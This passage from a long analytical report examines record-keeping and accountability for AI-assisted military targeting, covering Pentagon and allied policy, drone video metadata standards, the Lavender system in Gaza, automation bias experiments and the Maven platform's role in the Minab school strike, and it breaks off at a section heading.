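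The testing rules come closest to imposing a duty to record. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the armed services must collect data from it as the Pentagon's director of operational testing instructs. Before the department fields a new type of autonomous weapon, senior officials must normally also verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, inputs and use. These data are meant to reveal new faults and would help an investigator, but the director could reasonably ask for error counts without requiring a record of who approved each shot.

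The directive covers only weapon systems. Software built into a weapon that finds or prioritises targets for an operator falls under the rules for semi-autonomous weapons. A separate program that runs on a headquarters server and ranks trucks as targets probably does not, although it may have more influence on the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring such programs under the audit clause. Just Security recommends tighter definitions without a complete overhaul.

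In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review that some autonomous weapons need before development and fielding, but the waiver does not cover the audit clause.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted human judgement over the use of force.

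The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose public text does not require anyone to keep logs. Under "accountability", one of the memorandum's four policy pillars, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but these obligations do not include explaining a mistaken air strike.

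Two other passages are more useful for records. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, and its definition of this includes "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system". It also wants to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can hardly check for such changes unless it knows which version it is running, but it could know that without linking the version to each recommendation.

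The memorandum also called for a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. Either document could contain more detailed recording duties. The memorandum itself creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### Does the January 2026 strategy require audit layers?

The public text of the US military's AI strategy does not require audit layers for language models, although some software vendors say it does. An audit layer is software that records what goes into a model and what comes out. The strategy is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, and it does not mention audit layers, logs or traceability. It refers to a separate classified annex, which could contain a logging rule, but vendors cannot cite that annex in a sales document.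 Logging may still be a good purchase for a military buyer.

Most of the strategy is about speed. It calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and tells leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Frequent updates make version records more important. Someone investigating a March strike in December may find that the army has replaced the model several times since, and can replay the input through the original model only if the army kept that version.

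A few of the strategy's requirements could help with record-keeping, though that isn't their purpose. Components must keep catalogues of their data. Program managers must buy systems with documented interfaces, so that other companies can connect to them without the main contractor's help. One of those companies could supply a logging tool.

The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that are not in a statute. The ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are departmental policy, so the board could probably waive parts of them. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for program managers by Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, discusses the strategy alongside binding provisions of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which the board cannot waive. Congress passes such an act each year to set defence policy and approve spending levels.

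Earlier defence authorization acts gave Congress some oversight. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These notifications and reports cover policies and types of weapon, and need not mention individual mistaken strikes.

In 2026 a Senate committee approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require human judgement in planning attacks. If those testing rules became law, the board could not waive them. A legal duty to use human judgement would also give commanders a reason to keep evidence that they had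 used it, even if the law did not specify what form that evidence should take.

### Allied policies and international talks

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares several of the allied policies. The table gives the wording of these policies and of two international texts.

| Text | Status | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | Policy principles | AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals" |
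| Britain, JSP 936 (2024) | Directive to defence staff | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment by members | AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent"; "clear human responsibility shall apply" |
| Australia, AI policy settings (March 2026) | Defence policy | Uses must be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls |
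| UN expert group, guiding principles (2019) | Agreed by consensus; not binding | "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" |
| REAIM, Blueprint for Action (2024) | Voluntary | Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace AI outputs |

JSP 936 has the most practical force of the six, because British defence staff must follow it. NATO lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles, but each member decides how to apply them to its own forces.

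The Australian policy requires legal reviews of new weapons but, according to an article in The Cove, does not yet set an operational standard for commanders. The article imagines an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94 from a model that an ally supplied. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Neither can tell from published Australian doctrine how the law's general rules apply to the recommendation. The ally may also hold the only log of how the model produced it.

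The article suggests procedures that units could try before formal doctrine arrives. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a note on where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving the strike. A later review would record the model, the score, the evidence used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Each unit would also set how long to keep these records. These procedures are closer to a usable audit trail than anything in the table, but they are one article's proposal.

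The article also calls for a new legal review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. This would be difficult given the American 30-day target, because Australian lawyers working with American software might have to review a new model several times a year.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons meets under a treaty on conventional weapons. In September 2025, forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. Australia did not join them, and has co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover decision support.

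REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, also covers decision support, but its texts are voluntary and support for them has weakened. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

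### What drone footage proves about the sensor

Armed forces have long had detailed recording rules for drone video, because allies need to read one another's footage. STANAG 4609, a NATO standardisation agreement, sets a common format. The accompanying data follows standards from the US Motion Imagery Standards Board, including ST 0601, which covers drones.

Under ST 0601, the drone inserts small packets of data into the video stream. Each packet starts with a 16-byte code that identifies its type. Then comes a list of items, each with a number, a length and a value. For example, an item might contain these four bytes, written in hexadecimal:

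05 02 71 C2

The first byte means item 5, the aircraft's heading, and the second means that the value is two bytes long. The value 71C2 is 29,122 in ordinary numbers. The standard spreads the 65,536 possible values over a full circle, so the heading is:

29,122 × 360 / 65,535 = 159.97 degrees

The table shows what some of the items might hold for the invented truck.

| Item | Value | What an investigator can establish |
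|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | 06:14:09.250000 UTC | When the drone took the picture, if its clock was right |
| Aircraft and image source | Drone 12, infrared | Which camera took it |
| Sensor position | Latitude, longitude, 3,000 metres above the ground | Where the camera was |
| Camera angles | 37 degrees below the horizon | Where the camera was pointing |
| Field of view and range | 2 degrees wide; 5,000 metres | How much detail the picture could show |
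| Frame centre | Latitude, longitude, elevation | Which piece of ground it shows |

The field of view is particularly useful because it helps an investigator work out how much detail an image contained. At 5,000 metres, a view 2 degrees wide covers about 175 metres. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers about 14 centimetres, so a six-metre truck seen from the side is 44 pixels long and a steel pipe 12 centimetres thick is narrower than one pixel. An investigator could conclude that neither the detector nor a person had much chance of telling the pipes from rocket tubes in that frame. In a standard-definition image, 640 pixels wide, the truck would be only 22 pixels long.

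The values are less accurate than their precision suggests. ST 0601 can store latitude in steps of about 5 millimetres, but satellite navigation is often wrong by metres. The drone also calculates the frame centre from its position and camera angles. At 5,000 metres, an error of 0.1 degrees in the angle moves the centre by about 9 metres to the side, or 15 metres nearer or further along the ground, which could place it on the wrong house.

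The data can also get out of sync with the pictures. If the camera is turning at 10 degrees a second and the data arrive a fifth of a second late, the recorded centre will be about 175 metres from the true one.

Each packet ends with a checksum, a number calculated by adding up the packet's contents. It catches transmission errors but not forgery, because anyone who changes the time stamp can calculate a new checksum. To make tampering detectable, a force would have to add hashes or signatures to the footage. It would also have to keep the original file, because a screen recording of the footage contains none of these data.

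ST 0601's own items describe the aircraft, the camera and the scene, but do not identify the software that later analysed the video. An investigator with the complete file for the truck would know where drone 12 was pointing, but not that detector 4.2 had labelled the truck a launcher or that the alert threshold was 0.70.

A companion standard, ST 0903, partly fills this gap. It lets a detector add the outline of each object found, a confidence score, and the name and version of the algorithm. These items are optional, so a video stream can comply with ST 0601 and contain none of them. A headquarters system may also read the video and store its own results in a separate database. Neither standard records whether an analyst viewed, rejected or passed on a detection. Other rules apply to the files that staff compile on individual targets.

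### Why a study rated traceability "Partial"

Engineers need a different record to find out why the detector made its mistake. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether American purchasing rules would produce one. It covers the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and the related policies and guidance. Its list of relevant documents, compiled in November 2025, has 20 entries.

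Records from real programs are hard to obtain, so the study used two invented programs. One was a targeting AI that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on equipment near the front line with a poor network connection. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The study took both through the planning phase and checked what the rules required the program office to do.

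A rule scored "Explicit" if it gave the office a direct instruction, "Partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" if there was no meaningful guidance. The targeting AI received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of data origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance that an office could overlook |
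| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review before development starts |

Lugo and Davis found the security rules comparatively strong. Program offices must assess their suppliers and tools, test security continuously and document the consequences of a breach. But the rules do not clearly require a record that connects a fielded release to the versions of its training data, its training settings, its model weights, the other software it uses and its configuration in the field. After a targeting failure, the team might be unable to tell whether someone had exploited the code, poisoned the training data, tampered with the model or supplied a corrupted component. It might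 also be unable to restore a version it knows to be sound.

The flight planner did not have this problem. It uses official data that other offices maintain, and it has no trained model, so ordinary version control is generally enough to reconstruct a release. The comparison suggests that the gap comes from the AI, not from a general weakness in the purchasing process.

One of the study's two authors made all the ratings, because only he had worked in defence acquisition, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. The ratings also cover only written rules, and a program office could keep excellent records without being told to, or could ignore an explicit instruction.

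The rating may also be too high for traceability, which shares a category with cybersecurity. Scored alone, traceability might have come closer to "Absent". The 20 documents do not include Directive 3000.09, but adding it would probably have changed little, since its audit clause does not specify a record either.

Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the purchasing process for AI, with compulsory records linking data versions to model weights. These records would greatly help an engineer trying to explain the score of 0.85. They would not show what the colonel saw, because Lugo and Davis focus on records of how a system was built and write little about logs of individual recommendations.

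### Cost, bandwidth and secrecy

The cost of storage is one practical reason for armed forces to resist more detailed logging. If a detector finds 20 objects in each frame of a video running at 30 frames a second, and each detection takes up 100 bytes, the log grows by 60 kilobytes a second, or 216 megabytes an hour. High-definition video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 2,250 megabytes an hour, so logging every detection adds roughly 10 per cent. A force that already keeps the video can probably afford the log. A force that deletes the video after a few days would have to spend more to keep both, and the log is much less useful without the pictures.

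Altering older systems and paying people to review the records are likely to cost more than storage. But armed forces want much of this information for themselves. The Department of War describes "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations as an advantage that no other military can replicate. However, developers could use such data to improve the next model without keeping the names of the people who approved strikes, so a force acting only in its own interest might discard information a court would need.

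Bandwidth is a more serious obstacle near the front line. The detection log in this example needs 480 kilobits a second, which many military radio links cannot spare. A hash would fit, but it cannot be used to restore the log if the enemy destroys the equipment. It would therefore make sense to also send a summary before each attack, with the time, location, model version, score and approver's code, which would fit into a few hundred bytes.

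The secrecy objection is the hardest to answer. A captured log could show an enemy which vehicles the detector recognises, the confidence threshold for an alert, and which intelligence sources supported an attack. An enemy who learned that the detector often mistook pipes for launchers could use pipes as decoys.

Encryption can protect a log on a captured drone. The drone encrypts each entry with a public key, and only headquarters holds the private key needed to read it. An enemy who takes the drone apart could not read earlier entries but might still learn a good deal from the detector itself.

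Encryption helps less once the logs reach headquarters, where staff must read them. A single archive of every strike would be valuable to spies. The force can divide the archive among several systems, restrict access and record who opens each file. It can also let inspectors with security clearance read the files on its own premises. Delaying disclosure reduces some of the risk, since a drone's position is of little use to an enemy a year later, but a detector's weaknesses may need to stay secret for as long as the force uses that model.

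These are good reasons to keep a log from the public, but they do not justify failing to create one, and they are weak reasons to withhold it from a cleared inspector. Secrecy can also protect reputations. The US Navy's public report omitted the Vincennes's position in Iranian waters, although Iran had every reason to know where the ship had been.

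## Lavender in Gaza and what a recorded human approval proves

Armed forces that promise human oversight of AI can point to a log entry recording who approved an attack and when. Such an entry proves that someone used that person's account to press a button, but not that anyone examined the target. An Israeli officer who used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza has described spending about 20 seconds on each of its suggestions. The Israeli military says its rules require far more than that, but a 20-second check and a thorough review could produce the same log entry.

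### What the officers described

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book that the magazine attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of incriminating features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group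 with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

People with high enough scores became potential targets. Four officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer, said this was the peak and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. He said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted the army when a marked person entered their family home, so that aircraft could bomb it. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

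A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, lists drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements among the sources that Israel's targeting directorate combines. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post report, describes Gospel as an umbrella system that also received estimates from other algorithms. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting directorate using Gospel generated 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, up from about 50 a year in Gaza before that.

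About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If the error rate of about 10 per cent held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

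The true error rate could also have been higher, because the sample tested only the threshold in use at the time. A lower threshold also flags people who resemble militants less closely. The staff who checked the sample may also have made some of the same errors as the software. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, a checker who relied on the phone records could also have mistaken the brother for the militant.

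The senior officer said that before approving a target he checked only whether the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, since the armed groups had no women. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he said, adding that he did dozens a day. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian deaths, but the estimate did not test whether the man was a militant.

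Such quick checks made it possible to approve targets on this scale. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

### The military's account

The IDF (2024), Israel's military, rejects these claims in a public statement that it last updated in October 2026. It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that neither tool selects targets or may be the sole basis for one. Its rules require three steps:

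1. A trained analyst examines the intelligence independently and identifies the target.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal and other advice and an individual estimate of the military advantage and civilian harm.

The military also told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that the tools had made its targeting more accurate and, if anything, minimised harm to civilians.

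Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The IDF does not say how long analysts spent or how many suggestions they rejected. It also does not say whether those rules were in force in October 2023.

The officers' evidence has weaknesses too. The 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work. The sources also seem to disagree about timing. Some said the army approved the general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants had stopped by about then. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

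RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems. The military had not done so when a 2025 article in the IEMed yearbook nonetheless concluded that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. The volume of targets is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

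### When an approval adds nothing

An approval is useful evidence that a target was valid only if the person approving it would probably have refused a bad one. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only for a woman's voice removes those ten and approves the other 990 people, 90 of them wrongly. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. The log contains 990 approvals, each with a name and a time, but they are almost no evidence of whether the men were militants.

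The officers said the most common errors involved phones that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. The voice check would have missed nearly all of these errors even if it had lasted longer, so an entry must record what the officer checked as well as how long the check took.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a person with enough time and the right information may accept a machine's mistake. Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence.

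In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

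Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average, they thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, so they did not trust it blindly. Armed forces still have a reason to use such aids, because the aided students responded correctly to 89 out of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for the others.

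Recording a person's name is meant to make that person more careful, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of the airline pilots in a simulated flight experiment that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a compulsory signature would not make a careless officer careful. A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is usually cited as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

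A second approver may help less than the IDF's three steps imply. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events (omission errors) and follow wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The crews shared one task, so the result may not apply to an intelligence officer who reviews the evidence separately, though it probably applies to one who sees only the analyst's summary and the same score.

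Military tasks have received less study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People with some background thus relied on AI most, although changing an answer was often the right thing to do.

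Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
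| Followed wrong advice, modelled for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets resisted wrong advice better, which suggests that automation bias is not a fixed weakness. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this, but they did not test the cause. The cadets were volunteers looking at still pictures, and they faced no enemy and no risk of killing civilians. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been tested extensively. In Gaza, the finding that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate may have had a similar effect. The senior officer said that his colleagues checked Lavender's suggestions at first but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

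The last row of the table is harder to interpret because it apparently includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received advice in a little under half of them, or about 519 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. An audit of real approvals would face the same difficulty in reverse. Unless the log records the analyst's own view from before the machine's advice, nobody can tell whether the analyst agreed with the advice or deferred to it.

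### The moral crumple zone

A log that names the approver also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator closest to an automated system may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they could barely control, which protects the system itself.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

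Lavender's approvers would be in a similar position if the officers' account is right, because people above them chose the threshold, accepted the 10 per cent error rate and decided that a check on the voice was enough. A log that recorded only approvals would contain thousands of entries by junior officers and none by the people who made those choices.

Elish does not argue that operators are blameless, and the officers in Gaza had some freedom to act. One of them chose the 1,200 extra names himself and later called it a serious decision. An officer who skipped a required examination would be more at fault than one whose commander had abolished it. To tell these two cases apart, an investigator needs the orders in force at the time, including any informal instruction to hurry.

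### Measuring the quality of an approval

Better records could expose many hasty approvals. The software could store what was on the approver's screen, for how long, and which sources the approver opened. A 1,000-word intelligence file takes about four minutes to read, so an officer who approved it after 20 seconds did not read it in that session. The log would also have to show whether another analyst had spent an hour on the file that morning, because 20 seconds might then be a reasonable final check.

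Each measure leaves something out, and people can distort it once they know that a supervisor is counting.

| Record | What it can expose | What it misses | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen contents | Evidence that the approver never had in view | Whether the approver looked at it | Display every window at once |
| Time spent | Approvals too quick for the material | What the approver was thinking about | Leave the file open and do something else |
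| Sources opened | Reliance on the score alone | Whether the approver understood them | Click through every source |
| Rejection rate | Near-automatic acceptance | Whether the rejected targets were the wrong ones | Reject a few at random |

A rejection rate below the machine's error rate shows that analysts approved some mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and analysts reject only ten, they approve at least 90 mistakes. A higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they caught the mistakes. Analysts who reject 100 suggestions at random will catch about ten mistakes and discard about 90 correct suggestions, even though their rejection rate equals the machine's error rate.

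The Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported after the 2021 war that Gospel had data on targets but not on what wasn't a target, because intelligence staff had discarded the material they judged not to be targets. The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

How software collects these records can change decisions. *Bias in the loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions, found that requiring some participants to type a corrected value whenever they flagged an error led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions. A targeting program that requires a written reason for each refusal but only a click for each approval would probably have the same effect. Requiring reasons for both would remove the imbalance, though busy officers might paste the same sentence into every file.

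A stronger test would follow the before-and-after design of the aircraft experiments. An analyst would examine the raw intelligence and record a judgement before seeing the machine's score. In Lavender's case, however, the analyst would know that the software had already marked everyone in the queue, so the force would have to mix in files on people with low scores and make sure that no mistake with those files could lead to an attack. This takes time, so it might be practical for only one file in 20.

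Independent re-examination is harder to manipulate. An inspector could pick 200 approvals at random and give the same material to other analysts who do not know the original decision. At half an hour each, this would take 100 hours. If these analysts reject 40 of the 200 targets, something is wrong with the approvals, however long the original officers kept the files open. Re-examination would still miss errors in the intelligence, such as the phone that had changed hands, unless someone gathered new evidence.

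None of these measures would reveal a bad policy that analysts applied carefully. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An analyst could spend an hour on each file, open every source and still reach the same answer as the machine if both used too broad a definition of "operative". Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the IDF disputes. To examine decisions like these, an inspector would need dated records of who set the threshold, the definition and the limit on civilian deaths, and what each person knew about the error rate.

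## Maven and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. At least 157 people died, 123 of them children. A preliminary American military inquiry found the United States responsible, and journalists traced much of the error to a targeting database that still described the site as a naval base. The Pentagon was using an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, to choose targets in Iran. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person or the software first proposed the school as a target.

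### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video using software. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Contractors trained detection algorithms on large amounts of drone and satellite footage, and Palantir built the Maven Smart System to show the results alongside other intelligence.

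Maven's algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia within months, in December 2017, according to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that American forces later used Maven to find targets around the Red Sea, and that the system contains technology from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and L3Harris. An investigator might therefore need records from several suppliers to explain one detection.

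According to Defense One (2026), the platform's three core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage. To generate targets, Maven compares open sources with classified ones, including the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. If the DIA's record of a building is wrong, Maven can repeat the mistake even when every algorithm works as intended.

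Maven can also repeat mistakes quickly. Work that used to take planners hours or days now takes minutes of clicking and dragging, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials cited in Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day, though reports differ on how much of this involved Claude, the language model Maven contained.

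### How a building becomes a target

The American rules for preparing targets are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). Aftergood (2016) quotes their warning in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions". The regional command running the war, US Central Command in the case of Iran, must produce electronic target folders and maintain the target lists. It can hand some of the intelligence work to other organisations but must still ensure that the result meets its commander's requirements.

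The Joint Chiefs recognise five types of target: facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. Staff develop each type in basic, intermediate and advanced stages. For a facility, they must follow standards for written remarks, annotated images and aimpoints (the exact spots that weapons should hit). The Joint Chiefs also rank the sources from which staff may take coordinates. At Minab, planners apparently had the right coordinates for the building but did not know it was a school.

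The central store of this information is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder reports that it dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and the DIA is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

An analyst who notices an error in the MIDB often cannot correct it directly. The database has a controlled section for intelligence that approved experts have validated. Only accounts with the code of the "responsible producer", the organisation in charge of that subject, can create, update or delete records there. Other authorised users submit a data change request, which the responsible producer reviews. This keeps rumours and careless edits out of the database. But a correction then depends on the responsible producer acting on a request, and on somebody creating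 that request in the first place, as with Boeing's removal record.

Staff can then vet a target by checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate. They also validate it, which under the joint targeting manual JP 3-60 means checking that an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. In a war against an enemy navy, a building that staff believe belongs to that navy will easily pass validation, so vetting is where they should discover that it is a school.

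Vetting is optional under current doctrine, according to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that no commander could reasonably skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. The 2016 standards set a timeframe for "expedited" vetting, so even a command short of time had an approved way to vet targets.

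### What American analysts knew about the school

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. The school had its own entrance by 2016. It also had a website and was active on social media, so an analyst could have found it using public sources.

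According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, at least one analyst flagged changes to the site in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's headline describes a note saying that the site was a school, but its article mentions only changes to the site. The difference matters because a reader could have acted at once on the word "school" but would have needed to check the site again after reading a note such as "new wall". Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

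According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the satellite picture dates from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. The age of the database's label would then explain why the school was hit better than the age of the picture would. Somebody may have looked at a picture of a walled-off building and accepted the database's description of it as part of a base.

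CNN reported in July that commanders had also received warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three anonymous sources' account that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior officers bypassed these alerts. According to Common Dreams, two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war. Analysts had been unable to update everything in time.

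One news organisation obtained this account from unnamed sources, but it fits the Los Angeles Times's findings and the reported results of the preliminary inquiry. The sources described warnings about the intelligence behind the target list. It isn't clear whether an alert appeared on the school's own record or commanders received a general message that much of the list was old.

Even the time of the attack is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts it at about 10:45 a.m., while Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at about 11:16, and an Iranian newspaper that put it at 11:20. The military's launch and impact logs could presumably establish the time to the second. The half-hour matters because the school had just announced it was closing, and parents were on their way to collect their children. A drone overhead might have shown commanders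 the parents arriving while there was still time to cancel the attack.

Early reports put the death toll between about 165 and 175, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered an official total of 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars does not accept a government's figures without independent sources, so it matched names against news reports and relatives' accounts. By October it had identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths. Most of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys, although people often call the school a girls' school.

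### Did Maven recommend the school?

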